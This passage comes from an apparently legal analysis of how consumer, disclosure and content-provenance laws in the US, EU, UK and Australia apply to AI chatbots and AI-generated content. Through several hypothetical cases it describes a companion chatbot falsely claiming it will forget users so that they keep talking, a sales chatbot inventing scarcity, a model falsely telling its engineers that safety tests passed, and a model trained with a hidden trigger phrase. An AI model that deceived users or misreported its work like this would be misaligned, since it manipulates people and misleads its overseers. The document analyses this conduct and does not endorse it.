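The pattern has continued under a new administration. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about "Active Listening", a marketing service that they described as AI-powered. The buyers were businesses, but the FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers.

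Some cases against companies with "AI" in their names have little to do with AI, because a company that doesn't use AI could break section 5 in the same way. In October 2026 the FTC sent more than $15.8 million to customers of Cleo AI, a cash advance app. *FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers* (2026) explains that the agency had accused the company of misleading people about how much cash they could get and when, and of making subscriptions hard to cancel.

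The largest British and Australian actions are similar. Both concern how Microsoft sold its AI assistant, Copilot, rather than anything Copilot told a user. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) has sued Microsoft for allegedly misleading about 2.7 million customers after it added Copilot to Microsoft 365 and raised prices. In *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the ACCC alleges that Microsoft told subscribers to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel, without disclosing a third option. In July 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating whether Microsoft had similarly obscured a cheaper plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*.

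This imbalance probably exists partly because a chatbot's false claims are harder to detect and prove than an advertisement's. An advertisement is public and roughly the same for everyone, while a chatbot makes its claims in private conversations and words them differently each time. Customers who believe a false answer have no reason to complain, and the company holds the logs. Most of the FTC's cases ended in settlements, so they are better evidence of what the agency will allege than of what a court would accept.

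### The Rytr order and the suppliers of AI tools

The fifth company in the 2024 sweep, Rytr, sold an AI writing assistant that could generate reviews, and some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of them. The FTC alleged that the tool's likely only use was to facilitate fake reviews, and it brought one count of deception and one of unfairness under section 5. In December 2024 Rytr accepted an order banning it from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chair.

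On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside. It decided that the facts in its own complaint did not amount to a violation of section 5, and that the order burdened innovation without benefiting consumers. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under a White House plan that required it to review old AI orders. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the FTC's main legal objection, which was to condemning a service merely because someone could misuse it.

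This affects the software firm in Case B. Under the 2024 theory, a supplier could be liable for offering a tool whose main use was deception, even if only its customers deceived anyone. The current FTC is unlikely to pursue a supplier on that basis alone. But the decision does not protect companies that deceive people themselves. Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* reports that, in the same announcement, the FTC promised to keep pursuing those who use AI to break the law or who mislead consumers about what their AI can do.

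A future FTC could also revive the theory, since no court has ruled on it. The maker of a similar tool might face more legal risk in Britain if it offered the tool to traders as a way to get fake reviews.

### AI that lies to customers

The closest American precedent is the case against NGL, an app for receiving anonymous messages that was popular with teenagers. The FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney alleged that NGL sent users fake, computer-generated messages that seemed to come from real people, then charged them for a subscription that was supposed to reveal the senders. They also alleged that it made false claims about using AI to filter out bullying. The company settled in 2024 for $5 million. The claim about the automated messages required no new legal theory, even though the system was very simple, and it's hard to see why a language model that wrote better messages would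 change the analysis.

Newer cases concern what a general-purpose chatbot tells people. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the company's misrepresentations about ChatGPT led to harms that include suicides and addiction among minors. The state asked for a temporary injunction in September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). At least eight more states took action in October, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged suicidal behaviour, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced paranoid thinking, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children* (2026).

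Even in these suits, the states rely partly on the familiar theory. They accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's risks, and cite its answers as evidence that the risks were real. A court could rule for the states without deciding whether a false answer from ChatGPT is itself a deceptive practice.

The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive acts. It confirmed this to CBS and ABC on 30 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), but those reports did not identify the conduct being investigated.

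In a July 2026 draft policy statement, the FTC proposed a more unusual theory, that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) explains that the problem would be the lack of clear disclosure. On this view, users have a false belief about how the company produced the answer, regardless of what they believe about its content.

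The argument is weak as a general rule. Every developer shapes its model's outputs, and a reasonable user who knows this is not misled when a developer doesn't disclose one more adjustment. The argument is stronger where a company has advertised its model as unaltered, or where the adjustment works against the user. For example, it would apply better to a company that secretly trains its companion chatbot to keep people online than to one that changed its model to comply with Colorado law.

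### Who answers for what a chatbot says

The best-known decision comes from Canada. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. It then argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024, calling it "a remarkable submission", as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts.

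The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site over another. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

*Moffatt* does not bind courts in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia. It is a small-claims decision based on negligent misrepresentation, a civil claim for careless false statements, rather than on a consumer statute. Its reasoning is still hard to dispute, because a chatbot has no money or legal personality, and nobody would be liable for what it says if the company were not.

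The CMA takes the same position in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published in March. The guidance holds a business responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. The CMA expects the business to test the agent before deployment, have people check its answers regularly and fix problems quickly. It gives the example of an agent that keeps misinforming customers about their cancellation rights. It also warns about invented answers, which it expects businesses to catch through human oversight and does not accept as an excuse. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the CMA can enforce the underlying law itself.

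In *Google v ACCC* (2013), Australia's High Court held that Google had not engaged in misleading conduct by displaying advertisers' false claims in its search results, because ordinary users would understand that the claims came from the advertisers. A retailer can't use this argument about its own sales chatbot, since shoppers reasonably take the chatbot's claims as the retailer's. The firm that built the chatbot might use it, but its position is weaker than Google's if its model composed the false claim. Australian law also covers anyone knowingly involved in another person's breach, so a supplier that knew about false stock claims and kept helping to produce them could be liable.

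Context affects how far a customer can rely on an answer. Someone asking about an airline's fares has good reason to believe the airline's own support chatbot, and less reason to believe a general-purpose assistant that comes with a notice that it makes mistakes. A general warning won't protect a company whose chatbot repeatedly makes the same false claim about the company's own product.

### Whether intent matters

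The main tests don't require intent to deceive. An honest mistake can be deceptive under section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, unfair under the UK's rules on misleading information, and misleading under section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law. These tests therefore treat a falsehood the same way whether the system learned to deceive or made a mistake, because the customer receives the same false information and the company deployed the system.

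Intent is still useful as evidence. If a retailer tells its chatbot to say that stock is low, it presumably expects the claim to sell coats, which is good evidence that the claim affects shoppers' decisions. Where nobody intended the deception, an authority can look at sales or usage figures instead. Knowledge is a legal requirement mainly in two cases. Australia requires it for accessories, meaning those who help someone else break the law, and California's False Advertising Law requires at least carelessness. Knowledge can also affect which penalties are available.

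### Case A under each law

The companion chatbot's story about losing its memory is a false factual claim about how the product works. The company could argue that reasonable adults treat a companion's pleas as role-play. That defence might excuse "I'll be so lonely without you", but a user has no way of knowing that a statement about memory is fiction.

Under section 5, the claim is probably deceptive. It is likely to affect what users do with the service, because training favoured it for that effect. The FTC's case is stronger if users pay monthly and stay subscribed for fear of losing the companion. Unfairness is harder to prove. Lost evenings and distress may not be enough, though unwanted subscription charges or damage to health could be. The same facts would support a case in California under the "fraudulent" part of the Unfair Competition Law. California's separate companion chatbot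 statute adds other duties.

In the UK, the claim is false information about a product, but an authority must connect it to a transactional decision. Paying for another month is such a decision, but it is doubtful whether chatting for another twenty minutes on a free app is one. If the chatbot uses a lonely user's attachment to pressure them to keep paying, the rule on undue influence may also apply.

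Australia's section 18 covers the false claim without proof of a purchase, and section 29 probably does too, since the claim is about the product's performance. From July 2027 the unfair trading ban will make the case even easier, because the time users waste in unwanted conversation can count as detriment. The ban could apply even if the claim were true. A company that deleted a companion's memory whenever a user logged off, in order to make leaving painful, might well be manipulating its customers without misleading them.

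### Case B under each law

The false stock claim is one of the simplest cases in consumer law because it concerns a product on sale and is meant to hurry the buyer. The retailer breaks section 5, both California statutes, the UK's ban on misleading information and section 18. If the chatbot also falsely says that the item will be available only until tonight, the UK's list of always-unfair practices applies, so nobody has to consider what an average consumer would have done.

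Section 29 is less certain to apply, because its list does not mention stock levels and the ACCC would have to connect the claim to a listed subject. This will matter less from July 2027, when a new ban on unfair trading practices begins. *Australia's new unfair trading practices regime* (Thompson, Hick and colleagues, 2026) includes misleading low-stock cues among the tactics that the ban may cover.

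The accurate message about two coats left on the page would probably also break these laws, since each covers true statements that create a false impression.

The software firm faces much less legal risk, as long as it supplied an ordinary sales chatbot and did not know about the instruction. Its risk increases if it advertises false scarcity as a feature, or if it learns what the retailer is doing and helps to tune the messages.

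### Why Cases C and D fall outside

In Case C, the model misleads engineers rather than consumers, so section 5 and the UK rules do not apply. Section 18 does not mention consumers, but it covers only conduct "in trade or commerce", which the High Court of Australia has interpreted narrowly.

In *Concrete Constructions v Nelson* (1990), a foreman told a building worker that bolts secured the grates over a shaft. They didn't, and the worker fell. Although the company was plainly a business, the court held that the foreman's statement was not made in trade or commerce because it was an internal communication about how to do the work. A model's false report to its developer's engineers closely resembles the foreman's statement.

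Consumer law becomes relevant to Case C only when the company deals with people outside it, for example by telling customers that the model passed tests that nobody ran. That would be a statement about its product's safety, and California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI relies partly on alleged statements of this kind.

Consumer law does not apply to Case D, because the laboratory sells nothing and its publication describes the model truthfully. If the laboratory later sold the model and hid the trigger phrase, consumer law would apply to the sale and the concealment, but the training would still be lawful.

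## Telling people that they are talking to a machine

A chatbot that passes as a human deceives people about who they are dealing with, even if everything else it tells them is true. General consumer law covers this mostly when the false impression could affect a purchase or other commercial decision. The EU and California also have specific disclosure laws, which differ in who must tell people and when.

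| Law | Who must disclose | When | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | The provider | Whenever a system interacts directly with people, unless it is obvious that it is AI | None in the Act, but the guidelines expect them for companions and other risky uses |
| California's bot law (SB 1001) | Whoever uses the bot | When they would otherwise be hiding that it is a bot, in order to deceive someone into a purchase or a vote | None |
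| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | The platform's operator | When a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, and always for known minors | At least every three hours, for known minors |
| Adam's Law (SB 1119), from 1 July 2027 | Operators that allow children | Always, for child users | Periodically, in long conversations |

### Article 50(1) of the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Article 50* page gives the text of this duty, which has exceptions for cases where this is obvious and for some law enforcement systems. Systems already on the market had no grace period for this duty. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the details but,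 like its guidelines on the bans, are not binding.

The duty to disclose applies only when a person interacts directly with an AI system. It does not cover an employee who uses AI to help write to a customer, but a company is not exempt merely because a human could step in. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking and negotiating, must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting. If a provider cannot predict whom its agent will contact, it should design the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a human.

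Providers can choose the form of the notice, as long as it is clear and comes no later than the first interaction. A banner reading "You are interacting with an AI system" is enough in most cases. The European Commission rejects several weaker methods when a provider uses them alone:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions
- a watermark that only software can read
- a vague label such as "assistant"
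- a general statement that the website uses AI

Under the guidelines, reminders after the first notice are likely to be necessary for children and other vulnerable users, for companion chatbots, and for services such as financial or health advice, where being misled is a greater risk. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused about it.

The exception for obvious cases applies if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would realise that they are dealing with AI. The guidelines limit it to cases with "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot whose replies people may mistake for a human's does not. The provider cannot rely on the exception if children or other vulnerable people can use the system and would find it less obvious that it is AI.

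The Commission's position is arguably stricter than the Act, which refers to a reasonably well-informed person rather than the most vulnerable user. A court might disagree, but a banner costs so little that few providers have much reason to bring a case.

In Case B, the software firm, as the provider, must notify shoppers regardless of who rents its chatbot. Article 50(1) places no duty on the retailer as a deployer. But if the retailer retrains the chatbot and runs it under its own name, it becomes the provider of a new system. If it only gives the chatbot a human name and photograph, it may still breach consumer law by misleading shoppers. In Case C, the engineers know they are using AI, so the obvious-case exception applies. A notice that the model is an AI would not correct their false belief about the safety tests.

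### California's 2018 bot law

California's bot law sounds broader than it is. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), a violation has several parts, and a plaintiff or prosecutor must prove them all:

1. Someone uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California.
2. They intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
3. They do so in order to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
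4. Their aim is to encourage a commercial purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

A bot that poses as a human therefore does not break this law if it describes a product honestly, or if its only purpose is to keep a lonely person company. The law also defines a bot as an "automated online account", which fits a fake social media profile better than a chat window on a shop's own website.

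Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that a bot is a bot avoids liability under SB 1001, even if everything else the bot says is false. In Case B, the retailer might break this law if it presented its chatbot as a human sales assistant while the chatbot made false claims about shortages. With a clear notice, the retailer would comply with SB 1001, but the false stock claim would still break consumer law.

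SB 1001 defines an online platform partly by a threshold of ten million monthly US visitors or users. This definition matters only because the law imposes no duty on those platforms' service providers, so the threshold does not exempt smaller companies. People deceived by a bot cannot sue under SB 1001 itself, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2019). A bill to amend the law stalled in committee in August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).

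California has since passed a law on customer service chatbots, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. The June version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609* (2026) analysis, required large private businesses to disclose their use of these chatbots and give customers timely access to a human.

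### California's companion chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes some video game characters, simple voice assistants and bots used only for purposes such as customer service. It applies to operators, meaning those who make the platform available to users in California.

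An operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human, even if nobody intended to mislead them. But the operator of an app advertised as an AI friend may not have to give adults this notice, because a reasonable user would already know that it is an AI.

An operator must give the notice to any user it knows is a minor. During a continuing conversation, it must also remind these users at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. These extra duties do not apply when the operator does not know a user's age.

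Under the suicide-prevention rule, an operator may not let its chatbot engage with users of any age unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of it online. From 1 July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes the number of referrals they made.

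Anyone who suffers an injury because of a violation can sue for an injunction, legal costs and damages of $1,000 per violation or their actual loss, whichever is greater. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right attracted attention when the law passed because of the potential for large claims. But a user who was not given a required reminder must still show that its absence injured them, which will be difficult if they already knew they were talking to a machine.

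### Adam's Law and the rules for children

On 10 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, which will replace California's rules for minors. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. According to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, Raine had received tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law.

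The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. The protections no longer depend on what an operator knows about a user's age. By default, children can use a companion chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. Periodic notices that the chatbot is AI must use language suited to a child.

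The law also restricts what a chatbot may tell a child, which a disclosure rule does not. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent it from:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- discouraging the child from taking breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- asking for purchases or gifts as necessary to maintain the relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
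- flattering the child excessively

These rules partly revive a 2025 bill that Newsom vetoed. As introduced, that bill would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, confirms that the new list builds on the vetoed bill.

If a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the statute requires the chatbot's operator either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents in such cases, but the statute lets them offer the crisis line instead. The operator must also notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

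The text also appears to leave a six-month gap. It deletes SB 243's duties to known minors without setting a date, so under California's usual rule the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties do not start until 1 July. Unless the legislature fixes this, neither statute will require three-hour reminders for children during the gap. Operators will still have to maintain a suicide-prevention protocol and give notice if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human.

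### US federal action

No general federal statute requires companion chatbots to identify themselves. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they tested for harm to children, made money from users' engagement and informed users and parents of the risks. The FTC used its power to conduct studies, which it can do without suspecting a company of breaking the law.

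In Congress, the best-known proposal on minors is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. The original bill would have banned companion chatbots for minors. It would also have required every chatbot to tell users of all ages that it was not human, both at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

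The UK and Australia regulate chatbots mainly through online safety law, which deals more with harmful material than with whether people know they are talking to a machine. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search services, pornography sites and services where users share content with each other. In November 2024 its regulator, Ofcom, said that this includes chatbot services whose users can share chatbots or their output with other users. A companion chatbot that talks privately to one person, and neither searches the web nor produces pornography, could fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap by extending the duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots.

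That extension would not in itself require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine. British users have to rely on consumer law for that. A dating service that passed off chatbots as real members would probably break consumer law, because its customers would be paying to meet people.

In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry codes that cover companion chatbots. The codes took effect in March 2026 and require services to protect children from sexual material and content that encourages self-harm, including by checking users' ages where the risk is high. These protections apply even if the child knows that the chatbot is a machine. As in Britain, a business whose chatbot poses as a person may break the country's general ban on misleading conduct.

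### What disclosure achieves

People seem to find an argument about as persuasive when they know that it comes from an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Participants were randomly assigned to be told that the author was an AI, that the author was a human expert, or nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. About 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved.

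Boissin, Costello and colleagues found much the same for conversations as for single messages in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025), even though people in a conversation can question the speaker. Their 955 participants discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a language model that argued against it. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was a human expert. Both groups became less confident in their beliefs, with no significant difference between them.

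An older experiment suggests the opposite. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. The chatbot sold as well as proficient human staff when customers weren't told it was a machine, but telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80 per cent. Customers may be less wary now that many of them use chatbots every day.

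These results are compatible if disclosure mainly affects whether people engage. A customer who dislikes sales bots can hang up, while someone who stays to listen judges the argument much as they would a human's. Even then, disclosure is worth requiring because it lets people choose whom they deal with and defeats frauds that depend on impersonation. But none of these experiments tested months of conversation with an AI companion, and they give little reason to expect a banner to protect someone already attached to their companion.

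### Case A: a chatbot that admits it is a machine

If the company in Case A displays "You are talking to an AI" at the start of every conversation and repeats it each hour, it probably satisfies Article 50(1), and it does more than SB 243 requires. The chatbot can still tell a user who tries to leave that it will lose all memory of them.

Telling users that they are talking to a machine may even make a chatbot more convincing when it falsely threatens to forget them overnight. Nobody would believe this threat from a human friend, but software can lose its data, and most users have no way to check.

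Companion apps already pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined 1,200 farewells on popular apps and found manipulative replies, such as appeals to guilt, in more than a third. In their experiments with about 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to fourteen times.

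The company cannot use its notice as a defence to the EU's ban on harmful manipulation, because the European Commission says that complying with Article 50 does not make a system lawful. In California, SB 243 does not prohibit the lie, even if the user is a child who has just received a reminder to take a break. Adam's Law will cover that situation from July 2027, because the chatbot would be discouraging a child from taking breaks. An adult told the same lie will still have to rely on consumer law.

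## Marking AI-generated content and tracing its origin

The EU and California require many companies that generate synthetic content to attach information about its origin, or provenance, because a notice inside a chatbot doesn't reach people who see a fabricated video elsewhere. The EU also requires businesses that publish deepfakes to label them visibly. How well these duties work depends on a few techniques, all of which can fail when people handle the content in ordinary ways.

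### How the techniques work

A visible label is a word or icon on the content, or a spoken notice in a recording. People can understand it without any software.

Metadata is information that a file carries alongside the picture or sound. An AI generator can record in the metadata that AI made the file and sign that record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed it and whether the file has changed since. The main standard is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the EU code's criteria for signed metadata (IPTC, 2026).

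A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, too faint for people to notice. In an image, it can consist of tiny changes across many pixels that a detector can find. In text, it has to influence the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, describes one way to do this. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the model chooses each token, a rule sorts the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the model favours tokens on the green list.

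Short texts are much harder to attribute reliably than long ones. If the lists are equally long, chance alone would make at least 60 per cent of the tokens green in about one in 350 passages of 200 tokens, but in fewer than one in a billion passages of 1,000 tokens.

Fingerprinting and logging leave the content unchanged. The provider keeps a record of each output, or a compact summary of it, and later compares a suspicious file with its records. This can work even after all marks have been lost from the content, but it requires the provider to store information about what its users made.

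| Technique | What it can prove | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Someone has declared that AI made or altered the content | People crop it out, or add it to real content |
| Signed metadata | The key's holder signed this record, and the file has not changed since | Screenshots, format changes and many uploads discard it |
| Watermark | The content probably came from a system that uses this pattern | Heavy editing, paraphrasing or a deliberate attack destroys it, or someone copies it onto real content |
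| Fingerprint or log | The content matches something the provider's system produced | Heavy editing prevents a match, or the provider deletes its records |

A missing mark proves nothing, because the content may have lost its mark or come from a system that never added one.

### Article 50(2): the provider's duty

Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, providers of systems that generate or manipulate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. The European Commission treats these as two separate requirements, so a watermark that nobody outside the company can check is not enough. The marking and detection must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other providers' methods, as far as technically feasible. A small company can't argue that a method is infeasible merely because it lacks the resources.

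The duty covers open-source systems and those that people use only at home. The provider must mark even a joke deepfake that someone makes for a family Christmas card. Article 50(2) does not apply to a model on its own, but a company that builds a product on someone else's model must ensure that the product's output is marked. It can rely on the model developer's marks but remains responsible if they are inadequate.

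There are three exemptions:

- assistance with standard editing, such as correcting grammar or removing red-eye from a photograph
- changes that do not substantially alter the material the user supplied or its meaning
- systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime

The Commission also excludes source code, very short outputs such as single words, and content that only machines will process.

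Edits are the hardest cases when deciding what must be marked. Translating a text or blurring a face needs no mark, but summarising a text or swapping a face does. Removing a person from a photograph requires a mark if it changes what the photograph means. One tool may do all of these, and the exemption depends on the particular edit.

Marking everything would be simpler for providers, but viewers learn little from a label if lightly edited photographs carry the same one as fabricated images. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta had labelled their real photographs "Made with AI" after minor edits, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

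Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) describes the Digital Omnibus's grace period for older systems, which ended on 2 December. Providers need not mark content generated before August, so plenty of unmarked material will lawfully stay in circulation.

### The code of practice

The Act does not prescribe a marking technique. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues set out a detailed way to comply in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies can choose to sign. They concluded that no single technique currently meets all four requirements for most content that can spread online. Signatories must therefore use at least two layers, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, so that one may survive if the other fails.

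Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark. The watermarking duty clearly applies to plain text longer than 200 tokens, although detection may be less reliable there, according to the code. Fingerprinting and logging are optional and cannot replace the required layers. Forensic detection, which looks for statistical traces of AI in unmarked content, is also optional; the drafters did not consider it mature enough.

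Signatories also accept duties that continue after generation:

- They keep recognisable metadata when someone feeds marked content into their system.
- They prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, except for legitimate purposes such as security research.
- They don't sell or promote tools for defeating the marks.
- They provide a free detector, though services with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use.
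- If they replace a detector, the new one must still recognise older marks.

A free detector is less useful if people have to guess which company's detector to try. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) reports that signatories must introduce a shared solution for detecting watermarks by 2 February 2027. According to Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026), Google has already been working with OpenAI, Apple, NVIDIA and others in connection with its transparency tools, which include the SynthID watermark.

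The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signing it does not prove that a company complies, but it makes supervision more predictable. A company that uses other methods must show that they work, and the Commission expects the company to compare them with the code's measures.

### Article 50(4): deepfakes and public-interest text

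Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear. They cannot rely on the provider's hidden marks, since viewers would need software to find them.

The Act's definition of a deepfake is broader than the everyday one. It covers AI-generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The deployer does not have to intend to deceive anyone. For example, an advertisement counts as a deepfake if an AI-generated picture makes the product look better than it is.

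The Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. On this reading, a realistic video of an invented flood victim is a deepfake, while a video of a dragon is not. This fits the Act's aim of preventing misinformation, since a video of an invented victim can mislead viewers as badly as a fake video of a real one. But it stretches the meaning of "existing", and a court that starts from the text might reject it.

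The code offers a free label icon with the letters "AI" or the equivalent abbreviation in another language. According to DLA Piper, a label should appear somewhere noticeable, such as the top corner of a video, and reappear during long or live broadcasts for people who join late. Audio needs a spoken notice at the start. If it is evident to the audience that a work is artistic, satirical or fictional, the disclosure can be less intrusive, for instance in the end credits. A deployer therefore can't publish a realistic fake as news and later call it satire.

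AI-generated text needs a label only if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, it needs no label if a person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for publication. The review must include fact-checking, not just a spelling check. If AI makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the text, the exemption no longer applies.

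The largest gap is that people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no labelling duty. The Commission applies this even to deepfakes that they post on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from their posts is acting professionally, but an unpaid enthusiast who fakes a candidate's speech doesn't have to label it under the AI Act, even if it reaches two million viewers. National law may still apply. DLA Piper gives the example of France, where it is a crime to circulate an AI imitation of someone's appearance or speech without their consent, unless the imitation is obviously artificial or is labelled as such.

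### California's AI Transparency Act

California regulates fewer providers and fewer kinds of content. The *California AI Transparency Act* applies to companies whose generative AI system is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. The National Law Review notes that the act covers images, video and audio but not text.

The legislature passed the law as SB 942 in 2024. A second law, AB 853, then postponed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that the providers' duties are now in force:

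- They must put a hidden, or "latent", disclosure in the content. As far as is feasible and reasonable, it must convey the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation or alteration, and a unique identifier.
- They must give users the option of adding a visible, or "manifest", disclosure.
- They must offer a free public tool that checks whether their system made or altered a piece of content.

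Both kinds of disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company by contract to keep the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure.

AB 853 extends the law to companies that do not generate content. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data in the content they distribute and show users whether AI made or altered it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms*. The rule covers social media, file-sharing services, mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. Where technically feasible, these platforms also may not knowingly remove provenance data that meets recognised standards. From the same date, websites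 that offer generative systems for download may not knowingly provide any that do not add hidden disclosures.

Starting in 2028, makers of cameras, phones and recorders must ensure that their new devices let users attach signed provenance data to what they record. This would help a photographer show that a real picture came from a camera, which becomes more useful as fakes improve.

California lets users choose whether to add a visible label, but will soon require platforms to display provenance. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires professional deployers to label deepfakes but only encourages platforms to preserve the marks.

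### Australia, the United Kingdom and Congress

Australia relies on voluntary measures. The government's guidance for business, *Being clear about AI-generated content* (2025), recommends labels, watermarks and metadata, but no law on marking requires companies to follow it. The UK also has no general duty to mark or label AI-generated content. In both countries, an AI-generated advertisement that misleads customers can still break consumer law, even if it is labelled.

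In April 2026, members of the US Congress reintroduced a bill that would require machine-readable disclosures in AI-generated content nationwide. For now, such requirements in the US come from state law.

### Free speech and election deepfakes

A law that makes people label their own speech can violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, as California found after passing two laws on election deepfakes in September 2024. One of them, AB 2839, prohibited people from knowingly distributing certain deceptive election content. It allowed satire that carried a disclaimer, which in a video had to be at least as large as any other text. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued, arguing that the disclaimer would fill the whole screen.

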